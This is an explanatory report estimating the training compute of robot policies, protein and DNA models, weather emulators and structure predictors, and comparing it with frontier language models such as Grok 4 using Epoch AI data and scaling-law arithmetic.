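# The training compute gap between frontier language models and models for robotics and science

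## Training compute, scaling laws and the models compared

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Models that control robots, predict the shapes of proteins, simulate materials or forecast the weather use far less. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimated that the leading models for robotic manipulation used about a hundredth as much training compute as frontier models. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it found 33. Most were language models, and none were biology models.

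The fraction may be small because these fields have underinvested in compute. In that case, a company with enough money could quickly close much of the gap and get much better robots and scientific tools. But these fields may instead lack the data for larger training runs, or benefit little from them. More spending would then achieve almost nothing until those conditions changed.

### Counting operations

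Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Developers of leading models now rarely publish their training totals, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to do this.

One way is to count the operations. A language model is a network of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, so another 4. Hence the rule of thumb:

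training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Repeated text counts each time the model trains on it. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ = 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch's database.

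The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. For large runs it is typically 30–50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. OpenAI stated that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. At 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that gives 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

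Where a developer discloses neither set of numbers, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores, by looking at what models of known compute score on the same tests. When Epoch checked this method on models with known totals, the inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The errors can be larger, and Epoch has listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP on one page and 2.1×10²⁶ on another. Epoch grades its database entries by uncertainty, with a margin of 3 times either way for "confident" ones, 10 times for "likely" ones and 31 times for "speculative" ones. A tenfold error in either number would not eliminate a hundredfold gap between two models, but a threefold difference may be only estimation error.

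The training compute figure covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, which can use more compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller. When developers build a model on top of an older one, Epoch adds the older model's compute to the total. For robotics models, this inherited compute is usually most of the total.

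### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI made the idea famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. According to their fits, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data.

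Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). From more than 400 training runs they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To show it they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat their own earlier Gopher, a model four times its size that had used about the same compute on far less text. Their formula is still the standard one:

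L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large N and D become because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the added loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the added loss from the limited amount of training text. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

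For Chinchilla, these constants give a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.16, on top of the 1.69 that no model can remove. With a hundred times the compute, a developer could train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens, which would reduce the two penalties together from 0.25 to 0.12. If there were no more text and all the compute went into a network a hundred times larger, the size penalty would nearly vanish but the data penalty would not change. The total would fall only to 0.18, and no larger network could bring it below 0.16.

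The same compute therefore removes half of the avoidable error in one case and about a quarter in the other. A developer short of text can also train on the same text more than once, and later work has extended the formula to cover this. However, the formula's constants were fitted to language data. Robot recordings and protein sequences have their own exponents and minimum loss, which researchers have not fitted in every case. A lower loss also does not necessarily make a robot better at physical tasks.

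### The models compared

A robot policy takes in camera images, readings from the robot's joints and usually an instruction in words, and outputs movements many times a second. It learns mostly from recordings of people steering robots by remote control. Many leading policies are vision-language-action models, whose developers take a network already trained on images and text, called the backbone, and train it further on robot data. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), for instance, is built on a vision-language model with 55 billion parameters. Epoch AI also lists policies that derive movements from video-generating models and others pretrained on simulations at massive scale. Most backbones are not frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes frontier AI and robotics as only weakly coupled, with robotics labs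 mostly scaling their own models on their own data, because smaller vision-language models already parse commands well enough.

Protein language models are trained in the same way as language models, but on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. During training, the model receives a string with some letters missing and outputs a probability for each amino acid in each gap. Doing this well requires learning which changes a protein tolerates, which makes the model useful for judging mutations and designing new proteins.

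A structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, also starts from the string of letters, but it predicts the positions of the protein's atoms, with a confidence score for each part. Its core training examples are structures that laboratories have determined by experiment, often over months. There are far fewer of these than known sequences.

Interatomic potentials replace a slow physics calculation. Given the elements and positions of a set of atoms, they predict the energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. A program can use the forces to move every atom a tiny step, then run the model again, and repeat this to simulate how a crystal melts or how ions travel through a battery. The training examples come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so a lab can make more data by using more compute. The usual count of training compute does not include the compute used to generate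 this data.

A weather emulator takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid (temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights) and predicts the state a few hours later, typically six. Feeding each prediction back in as input extends the forecast to ten days or more. Emulators learn from several decades of reconstructed past weather, and nobody can collect more observations from those decades.

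### The frontier in 2025 and 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5×10²⁶ FLOP, used 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, but warns that these figures rest on xAI's often vague public statements. A rough check by the hardware method suggests that the compute estimate is at least the right size. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 246 million hours at full speed would yield 8.8×10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 5×10²⁶, xAI would have needed a utilisation of 57%, which is on the high side, or about 28% if it used 8-bit arithmetic, in which the chip runs twice as fast.

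Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects them to stop adding to growth around 2027, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake any run longer than about nine months.

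The growth is a trend across companies, and some individual models depart from it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because reasoning training, which comes after pretraining, was for a time the cheaper way to improve a model. Josh You of Epoch, quoted in the article, did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

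Nobody outside the companies can say with any confidence how large the largest training run is at the end of 2026. Epoch's overview of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that the database can include only announced models. Announcements now seldom include the details needed for an estimate. One way to guess is to extend the trend. Epoch's trend line for frontier models stood at roughly 2.3×10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, below Grok 4, and sixteen months of fivefold annual growth would take it to about 2×10²⁷ FLOP.

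The limited evidence on particular models fits that only loosely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that the model took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which he later halved. The same analysis found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Anthropic itself gave a surprisingly low figure in December 2026. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports the company's statement that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training stages. A reply there pointed out that the statement covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

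Grok 5 is at the other end of the range. In a May 2026 stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said it was training the model at its Colossus II data centre. Epoch rates the site at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Training on the whole site for three months, at 35% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, would take about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. However, SpaceX also rents capacity there to Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have used the whole site for one run.

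The largest training run of late 2026 therefore probably used between 5×10²⁶ and 4×10²⁷ FLOP. Any ratio between today's frontier and a robot or protein model has the same eightfold uncertainty. Grok 4 is old by the standards of the field, but it is still the most reliable reference point.

### Two readings of the gap

Imagine that a lab trained a robot or science model with a hundred times the compute of the present best.

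On the headroom reading, compute is low in these fields because budgets are small and markets unproven, while existing data and methods would support far larger runs. A developer that used far more compute would therefore get a much better model. Error on new cases would keep falling along the trend seen in smaller runs. A robot would succeed more often, including with objects and in rooms absent from its training data, and a protein model would improve at the tasks biologists use it for. Competitors could soon follow by buying more hardware, since money had been the main obstacle.

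If data is the constraint, the lab would gain little from the extra compute. Developers already use about as much compute as is useful with the data they have, so the extra would go into training a larger network on the same recordings or structures. The data penalty, which is the part of the error due to limited data, would not shrink. Error on the training examples would keep falling, while error on new ones would level off, or even rise as the network memorised its examples. In robotics, a network this large might also run too slowly for the robot to react in time. Competitors would keep their chips for other uses and spend money on collecting data.

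Epoch AI leans towards explaining the compute gap in robotics by constraints such as scarce data and hardware. Several of the best robot policies come from companies that also train frontier models, and those companies could evidently afford larger training runs if they thought them worthwhile. But Epoch adds that if data and hardware become less scarce, developers could draw on the unused compute, and progress could speed up.

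The hundredfold run would be weaker evidence if the lab also bought new data. A model trained with a hundred times the compute on ten times the recordings might perform very well, and the headroom reading would look right even though the shortage of recordings had been the main constraint. To tell the two explanations apart, readers would need to know how the data changed.

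## How much compute goes into robot policies

Epoch AI estimates that leading manipulation models use about a hundredth as much training compute as frontier models, based on the ratio between two trend lines on 6 August 2025. Comparing the largest individual models gives a larger gap of 360 to 5,000 times, depending on which compute is counted toward the robot model.

### How Epoch AI made the comparison

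Epoch AI looked for robot models in two public reading lists of robotics research, its own database and suggestions from two robotics experts, then added some notable works these had missed. It kept only works that tested the model on a real robot handling real objects. Where a paper described several versions, it took the one that seemed most generally capable. This gave it compute estimates for 26 models.

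Fourteen of these were "leading" models, meaning they ranked among the five largest robot models when they were released. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. It did the same for frontier models released since 2018, also chosen for ranking in the top five at release, and divided one line by the other.

At the start of August 2025, the trend line for robot policies was at 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP and the line for frontier models was at 2.2×10²⁶, about 100 times higher. The ratio was about 45 in early 2018 and has grown slowly because the robot line rises about 4.5-fold a year and the frontier line about fivefold. The 90% confidence interval for the robot line in August 2025 runs from 5.7×10²³ to 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio could be from about 20 to about 400 with the frontier line held at its central value.

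The table gives Epoch's estimates for six of the best-known models, and how many times more compute Grok 4 used (5×10²⁶ FLOP).

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7×10²³ | 880 times more |
| OpenVLA | Stanford, Berkeley and others | June 2024 | 1.1×10²³ | 4,500 times more |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | October 2024 | 6.1×10²² | 8,200 times more |
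| Helix | Figure AI | February 2025 | 8.8×10²² | 5,700 times more |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8×10²³ | 860 times more |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, fine-tuned on DROID | NVIDIA, adapted by Meta AI | June 2025 | 1.4×10²⁴ | 360 times more |

Physical Intelligence and Figure AI are American robotics start-ups. GR00T is NVIDIA's line of policies for humanoid robots. Cosmos is a family of world models, which generate video of what is likely to happen next. DROID is a public dataset of about 76,000 robot demonstrations, totaling roughly 350 hours.

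The training compute of these models does not appear to have grown 4.5-fold a year. GR00T-N1.5 used almost exactly as much as RT-2 had two years earlier, and the three policies listed between them used less. When RT-2 came out, the largest frontier model in Epoch's data was GPT-4, which used 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, 37 times as much as RT-2. Grok 4 used 360 times as much as the largest robot model at the time of its release.

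### Whose compute counts

Most of the compute in the table went into training networks that had never controlled a robot. Epoch counts all the training a model's parameters have received if those parameters affect the robot's actions. For example, RT-2's 5.7×10²³ FLOP include the training of its backbone, PaLI-X-55B, and of the two networks that backbone combines, ViT-22B for images and a 32-billion-parameter version of the language model UL2.

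Epoch counts the earlier training because it improves what the robot can do, for example by helping it recognise objects or plan. Epoch could separate out the compute spent on robot data for 10 of the 26 models. Of these, GR00T-N1.5 used the most, at about 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of its total. Some of that data was synthetic or simulated.

The rule gives an odd result when a large language model only helps a robot choose what to do. In PaLM-SayCan, which Google presented in August 2022, the language model PaLM helped choose which of the robot's existing skills to use next, while separate, much smaller policies moved the arm. Google did not change PaLM's parameters for this, but because PaLM affected what the robot did, Epoch counted all of PaLM's training compute, 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP. That was above the frontier trend line at the time, so by this count a robotics system had already caught up with the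 frontier.

Epoch calls PaLM-SayCan its one major outlier, but it also lists Inner Monologue, another PaLM-based system, with the same compute a month earlier. A simple refit of Epoch's published points comes close to its robot line, but without the two PaLM systems, the refitted line falls to about 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025 and the headline ratio rises to about 230. The two systems also kept smaller models out of the top five. Reapplying the selection rule without them adds six more models, including OpenVLA, π0 and Helix, and raises the ratio to about 700.

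Epoch leaves out the compute used to run simulations or generate training data, as it does for frontier models. This omission is large for some robot policies. NVIDIA used Cosmos world models to produce training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest of those world models took an estimated 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, about twenty times GR00T-N1's total of 1.4×10²³.

Generating the data also took compute. NVIDIA used about 105,000 GPU-hours on its L40 chips to produce about 830 hours of synthetic robot video. Pretraining the policy took about 50,000 GPU-hours on H100s, according to *Training Data for GR00T N1*, a page by the data vendor Claru. An L40 has a little under a fifth of an H100's peak speed, so at equal utilisation generating the video took about 40% as much compute as training on it. For a policy that learned mostly in simulation, the compute not counted as training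 could be an even larger share.

### The gap between individual models

The largest 2025 robot models in Epoch's data came out only a month before Grok 4, so the two sides are close in date. Three ratios follow from them:

| Robot compute counted | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 2025 robot model (Cosmos fine-tuned on DROID) | 1.4×10²⁴ | about 360 times more |
| GR00T-N1.5, including inherited compute | 5.8×10²³ | about 860 times more |
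| GR00T-N1.5, training on robot data only | 1×10²³ | about 5,000 times more |

All three ratios are larger than Epoch's figure of 100 because the trend lines underestimate the compute of frontier language models and overestimate that of robot models. Grok 4 used a little over twice as much compute as the frontier line predicts for its date. The robot line, which the PaLM systems pull up, is higher than every robot model of 2025. It is 1.6 times the compute of the Cosmos model and four times that of GR00T-N1.5. Multiplying 100 by 2.2 and by 1.6 gives about 350, which matches the first ratio in the table apart from rounding.

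The last ratio is easier to picture in chip-hours. NVIDIA trained GR00T-N1.5 on about a thousand H100s. At 35% utilisation, those chips would take a little over three days, or 80,000 chip-hours, to perform 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours.

Totals that include inherited compute are useful for asking how much training a robot's abilities rest on. They are a poor guide to how far robot learning itself could scale, because a developer can change them at will. If Physical Intelligence attached its policy to a frontier model, its inherited compute would rise a thousandfold with almost no extra training by the company, and the robot might fold shirts no better. Something like this could soon happen in practice. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Figure already uses OpenAI's models for higher-level decisions, and that Elon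 Musk has described Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus robots. Under Epoch's rule, an Optimus directed by Grok 4 would close the gap completely.

The compute spent on robot data cannot jump in this way. It measures how much training has gone into movement and contact, and it is the quantity that a hundredfold larger robot training run would have to increase. The comparison is a little unfair to robotics, since a vision-language-action model does not have to relearn language and vision, but a gap of several thousand times is still large after allowing for that.

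### Robot policies in 2026

Epoch's comparison ends in the summer of 2025. Robot developers have released many policies since then, mostly without saying how much compute they used for training, but a few have given enough hardware details for a rough estimate. The estimates below assume 35% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Model | What is public | Compute for robot training (FLOP) |
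|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 256 GB200 chips for 120 hours | about 1×10²³ |
| LAP-3B | 64 TPU v6e chips for about 50 hours | about 4×10²¹ |
| TBD-VLA | about 1,600 hours on A100 chips | about 6×10²⁰ |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | size and architecture | undisclosed |
| GEN-1.5 (Generalist) | over eight months of pretraining | undisclosed |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (Google DeepMind) | built on a Gemini model | undisclosed |
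| LingBot-VLA (China) | 20,000 hours of robot data | undisclosed |

The most useful of these is GR00T N1.7, from April 2026. A copy of NVIDIA's model card includes a calculation of the energy used in training, which lists the number of chips and hours, for a total of 30,720 chip-hours. A GB200 chip peaks at about 2.5×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the run took roughly 10²³ FLOP, the same as Epoch's figure for GR00T-N1.5 ten months earlier.

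The model card lists electricity use of 41,288 kilowatt-hours. The same formula applied to Grok 4's H100 hours, at 700 watts per chip, gives about 190 million kilowatt-hours, or 4,700 times as much. Energy is only a rough proxy for compute because the GB200 is more efficient than the H100, but the ratio is close to the previous year's 5,000.

NVIDIA trained the previous version, N1.6, on a few thousand hours of remote-controlled robot recordings. For N1.7, it added 20,854 hours of video filmed from the point of view of people working with their hands (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's developer site, the whole pretraining set contains about 32,000 hours of real data and 8,000 hours of simulated data. The data therefore grew severalfold, but the compute apparently stayed close to N1.5's, unless the model card leaves out a stage of training.

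The total also includes the compute used to train the backbone, which for N1.7 is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. If its developers trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, that took about 2×10²³ FLOP, and the total for the whole policy is still well below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Academic policies use far less compute. *LAP* (2026) is unusual in also disclosing the experiments behind its final model. About 200 large training runs took 4,000 hours on the 64-chip system, against 50 hours for the final run. The project therefore used about 3×10²³ FLOP in total, more than NVIDIA appears to have used for N1.7's final run. A database like Epoch's would record only LAP's final run, which is one-eightieth of that total. *TBD-VLA* (2026) describes pretraining on 160,000 robot demonstrations with four A100 chips. VLA-Adapter, at the bottom of the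 range, trains in eight hours on one consumer graphics card, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field.

Robot policies are also still small. *H-VLA* (2026) compares several recent ones, with 3.3 to 7.7 billion parameters. Llama 3.1-405B has more than fifty times as many parameters as the largest of them, so training it takes proportionately more compute per token.

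π0.7, Physical Intelligence's newest policy, is in the same range. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a model of about 5 billion parameters, built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. While the robot works, a separate world model generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy can use them as goals. These pictures affect the robot's actions, so the world model should count under Epoch's rule. It has 14 billion parameters, half of them in a language backbone. With Llama 3.1's token count again, the policy's backbone would have inherited about 4×10²³ FLOP and the language half of the world model about 7×10²³. Whether π0.7 counts as larger or smaller than RT-2 could therefore depend on whether Epoch included an optional helper.

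The largest robot-related training run of 2026 that outsiders can roughly estimate was probably for one of NVIDIA's new world models. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a family of models that can generate robot actions as well as video. The smaller version, Nano, has 16 billion parameters, and the training data comprises 20 trillion tokens, according to Build Fast with AI, a vendor's blog and a weak source. If Nano used all its parameters on all those tokens, its training took 1.9×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the largest entry in Epoch's 2025 data. NVIDIA's next robot policy, GR00T N2, which the company has promised by the end of 2026, also takes the world-model approach.

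If the largest frontier run of late 2026 used between 5×10²⁶ and 4×10²⁷ FLOP, it took about 260 to 2,100 times as much compute as Cosmos 3 Nano and 5,000 to 40,000 times as much as GR00T N1.7's robot training alone. Among models whose compute outsiders can measure, the gap has not narrowed since 2025 and has probably widened.

### What the missing models could change

Epoch left out any model whose compute it could not estimate to within a factor of about 30, which ruled out many, including Gemini Robotics. It also searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger runs than those it lists, though it may have missed runs at companies that publish little. Of the six companies Rivière and Denain name as examples of the main ways to build robot foundation models, only Physical Intelligence and Figure have a 2025 model in Epoch's data. The other four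 are Google DeepMind, 1X, SkildAI and Generalist.

Gemini Robotics alone could change the ratio for total compute. Google DeepMind built it on Gemini 2.0 (The Daily Pac, *Top 10 Physical AI Models Powering Real-World Robots in 2026*, 2026), so under Epoch's rule its total includes all of that model's training compute. Google has not disclosed that amount. For earlier Gemini models, Epoch estimates 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 5×10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the base model of Gemini Robotics was in that range, Grok 4 used only 10 to 30 times as much compute. A smaller Gemini 2.0 model would leave a wider gap. These totals don't show how much compute Google used on robot data.

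Generalist's training compute is the more important unknown, because its models do not start from a pretrained backbone. The company trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, from scratch on more than half a million hours of recordings made by people wearing low-cost devices, so all of its pretraining compute counts as domain-specific. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that GEN-1's successor had been in continuous pretraining for over eight months by August 2026, but the company has not disclosed the number of chips or the size of the model.

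About 200 H100s running for eight months at 35% utilisation would match the training compute of the largest robot model in Epoch's 2025 data. A thousand would reach 7×10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. That is about seventy times the compute NVIDIA used to train GR00T-N1.5 on robot data, and it would cut the gap in domain-specific compute from 5,000-fold to about 70-fold. A well-funded start-up could afford a thousand H100s, so the true gap may be far smaller than the published one.

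A hidden run is much less likely to have closed the gap. To match Grok 4's training compute in eight months, Generalist would have needed about 70,000 H100s. That would have cost roughly $800 million at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Epoch's cost estimate for Grok 4. Frontier language model developers have hidden runs too, and matching any model larger than Grok 4 would take even more chips.

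## How much compute goes into protein, materials and weather models

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, took about 2.25×10²⁴ FLOP to train, 1.6 times as much as the largest robot model of 2025 in Epoch AI's data. All of that compute went into learning from DNA, whereas most of the compute behind a robot policy went into text and images. Counting only domain-specific compute, Evo 2 used about 22 times as much as NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5. Grok 4, a frontier language model, took about 220 times as much compute to train as Evo 2. The best-known structure predictor and weather emulator took less than a hundredth of Evo 2's compute, and for materials models even the order of magnitude is hard to establish.

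### The largest biology models

Genome models such as Evo 2 work like protein language models, but they learn from DNA, which biologists write with four letters instead of the twenty they use for proteins. Each letter is one token. Most of the biology figures in the table come from *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, which lists the training compute of Evo 2 and several other models.

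The last column compares each model with a frontier run of the same year: PaLM for 2022 (2.5×10²⁴ FLOP), GPT-4 for 2023 (2.1×10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B for 2024 (3.8×10²⁵) and Grok 4 for 2025 (5×10²⁶). For 2026, it uses the estimated range of 5×10²⁶ to 4×10²⁷.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier run used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | Google DeepMind | December 2022 | 36.7 million | 39 years of past weather | 7.5×10²¹, estimated from hardware | 330 times more |
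| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | BioMap, Tsinghua University | July 2023 | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6×10²³ | 35 times more |
| Evo 1 (DNA) | Arc Institute and others | 2024 | 7 billion | 300 billion tokens | 1.3×10²² | 3,000 times more |
| ESM3 (proteins) | EvolutionaryScale | June 2024 | 98 billion | 771 billion tokens | 1.1×10²⁴ | 36 times more |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | Arc Institute, NVIDIA and others | February 2025 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.25×10²⁴ | 220 times more |
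| EDEN-28B (DNA) | Basecamp Research, NVIDIA | January 2026 | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion tokens | 1.95×10²⁴ | 260 to 2,100 times more |

The rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) reproduces the totals for Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM. For ESM3 it gives only 4.5×10²³, less than half the listed figure, which would make sense if EvolutionaryScale trained on its 771 billion tokens about 2.4 times. In *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models*, EDEN's developers (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) put their largest run at 1.95×10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth more than the rule gives. The difference may come from the operations that relate each letter to the others in its sequence, which the rule leaves out.

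The compute totals for xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2 are lower than their reported hardware and training times suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, xTrimoPGLM trained on 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full speed those chips would have performed 3.4×10²⁴ FLOP, so a total of 6×10²³ implies a utilisation of only 18%. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, Evo 2 trained for several months on more than 2,000 H100s, but at 35% utilisation 2,000 H100s would have finished in 38 days.

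Both runs may have been inefficient or had long interruptions. The operation counts may also be too low, because Brixi and colleagues ignored sequence length, and training Evo 2 on stretches of up to a million DNA letters added operations. If the chips ran at 35% for three months, Evo 2 took about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used closer to 90 times as much compute than 220 times.

These runs are comparable in size to old or small language model runs. Epoch AI compared xTrimoPGLM with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. Evo 2 used almost as much compute as PaLM, which was about three years older. EDEN-28B came nearly four years after PaLM and used less compute. A more recent comparison is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It took 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. One of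 the largest biology runs on record is therefore about the size of a run for a small open language model.

Not all biology developers have moved to larger training runs. In 2026 Biohub, a research organisation, released ESMC, a protein language model from the same family as ESM3 that was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. The largest version has 6 billion parameters, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. If the average sequence is 200 amino acids long, as Epoch AI assumes for protein databases, one pass through the data takes 2×10²² FLOP. The developers would have had to repeat the data dozens of times to match ESM3's training compute. The compute for ProGen3, a family of protein models from the company Profluent, is harder to estimate. Profluent advertises the size of its dataset, but the calculation also requires the size of the network and the number of passes through the data.

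Individual projects can still move fast. Evo 2 took about 180 times as much compute as Evo 1, its predecessor of the year before.

### GraphCast worked by hand

GraphCast, the weather emulator in the table, shows why the rule of thumb works for some sciences and fails for others. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a 36.7-million-parameter network on the weather from 1979 to 2017, which is about 57,000 atmospheric states at four a day. If each state counted as one token, a pass through the data would take 6 × 3.67×10⁷ × 5.7×10⁴ = 1.3×10¹³ FLOP, which a modern chip could do in a fraction of a second.

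The actual training compute is hundreds of millions of times higher, partly because GraphCast reuses the same parameters across the globe for every state. Each state has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, and the network passes messages between 40,962 points on an internal mesh in 16 successive rounds. Later in training, GraphCast also had to forecast up to 12 steps ahead before each update to its parameters.

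Counting all this would require going through the network layer by layer. The hardware method is quicker. Lam and colleagues used 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for roughly four weeks, or 2.42×10⁶ seconds. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, give the chip's peak speed as 275 trillion FLOP per second. With the 35% utilisation assumed earlier for robot policies, the estimate is:

32 chips × 2.42×10⁶ seconds × 2.75×10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.35 = 7.5×10²¹ FLOP

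Utilisation is the weakest assumption in this estimate. Jouppi and colleagues report that a language model on a large TPU v4 system averaged about 60% of peak speed, and at that rate GraphCast would have taken 1.3×10²² FLOP. But they also warn that peak speed is a poor guide to real speed, and a network that constantly gathers small pieces of data from neighbouring points may spend much of its time waiting for memory. At 10% utilisation, the total would be 2×10²¹ FLOP. At 100%, it would be 2.1×10²² FLOP, so the estimate can be too low by at most a factor of three.

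Nearly every hardware estimate in the sciences has this weakness. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes a June 2025 version of the dataset with 368 models. Epoch knew how many chips the developers had used for 149 of them and how long training took for 80, but it had no utilisation figure for any of them.

When training compute can be estimated both from the hardware used and by counting operations, the two estimates can agree fairly well. For DNABERT, an early DNA model, Epoch estimated 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP from the hardware and 8×10¹⁹ FLOP by counting operations, and recorded a value in between.

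GraphCast is four years old, and newer emulators can be far larger. *AuroraGPT*, a presentation on training models on supercomputers, describes AERIS, a 2025 weather model in sizes from 1 to 80 billion parameters. AERIS treats every grid point as a token and learns from the weather of 1979 to 2018. On GraphCast's grid, again with four states a day, those 40 years make about 6×10¹⁰ tokens. One training pass over them with the 80-billion-parameter version would take about 3×10²² FLOP, four times the compute used to train GraphCast. This run is hypothetical, since that version may not have been trained to completion. The estimate shows that training on weather data can use more compute than GraphCast did, but not whether the forecasts would get better.

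### Structure predictors and materials models

The evidence for AlphaFold's compute is indirect. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's, which implies 1.5×10²² FLOP for AlphaFold. The article does not specify the AlphaFold version. If the comparison is with AlphaFold 3, from May 2024, then Llama 3.1-405B, from the same year, used about 2,500 times as much compute.

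Epoch AI's trend study of biology models suggests a smaller gap. It divides them into protein language models, which here include DNA models, and specialised models, such as AlphaFold, that predict a particular property. The top language models used about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones. If ESM3 is typical of the top language models, the leading specialised models used around 10²³ FLOP. The two comparisons may be consistent, because Evo 2 is larger than ESM3 and AlphaFold may not be the largest specialised model. Together they put the leading specialised models between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used 5,000 to 50,000 times as much.

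The two categories also overlap. Some structure predictors, such as Meta's ESMFold, build on a protein language model, so their compute totals include the compute used to train that model.

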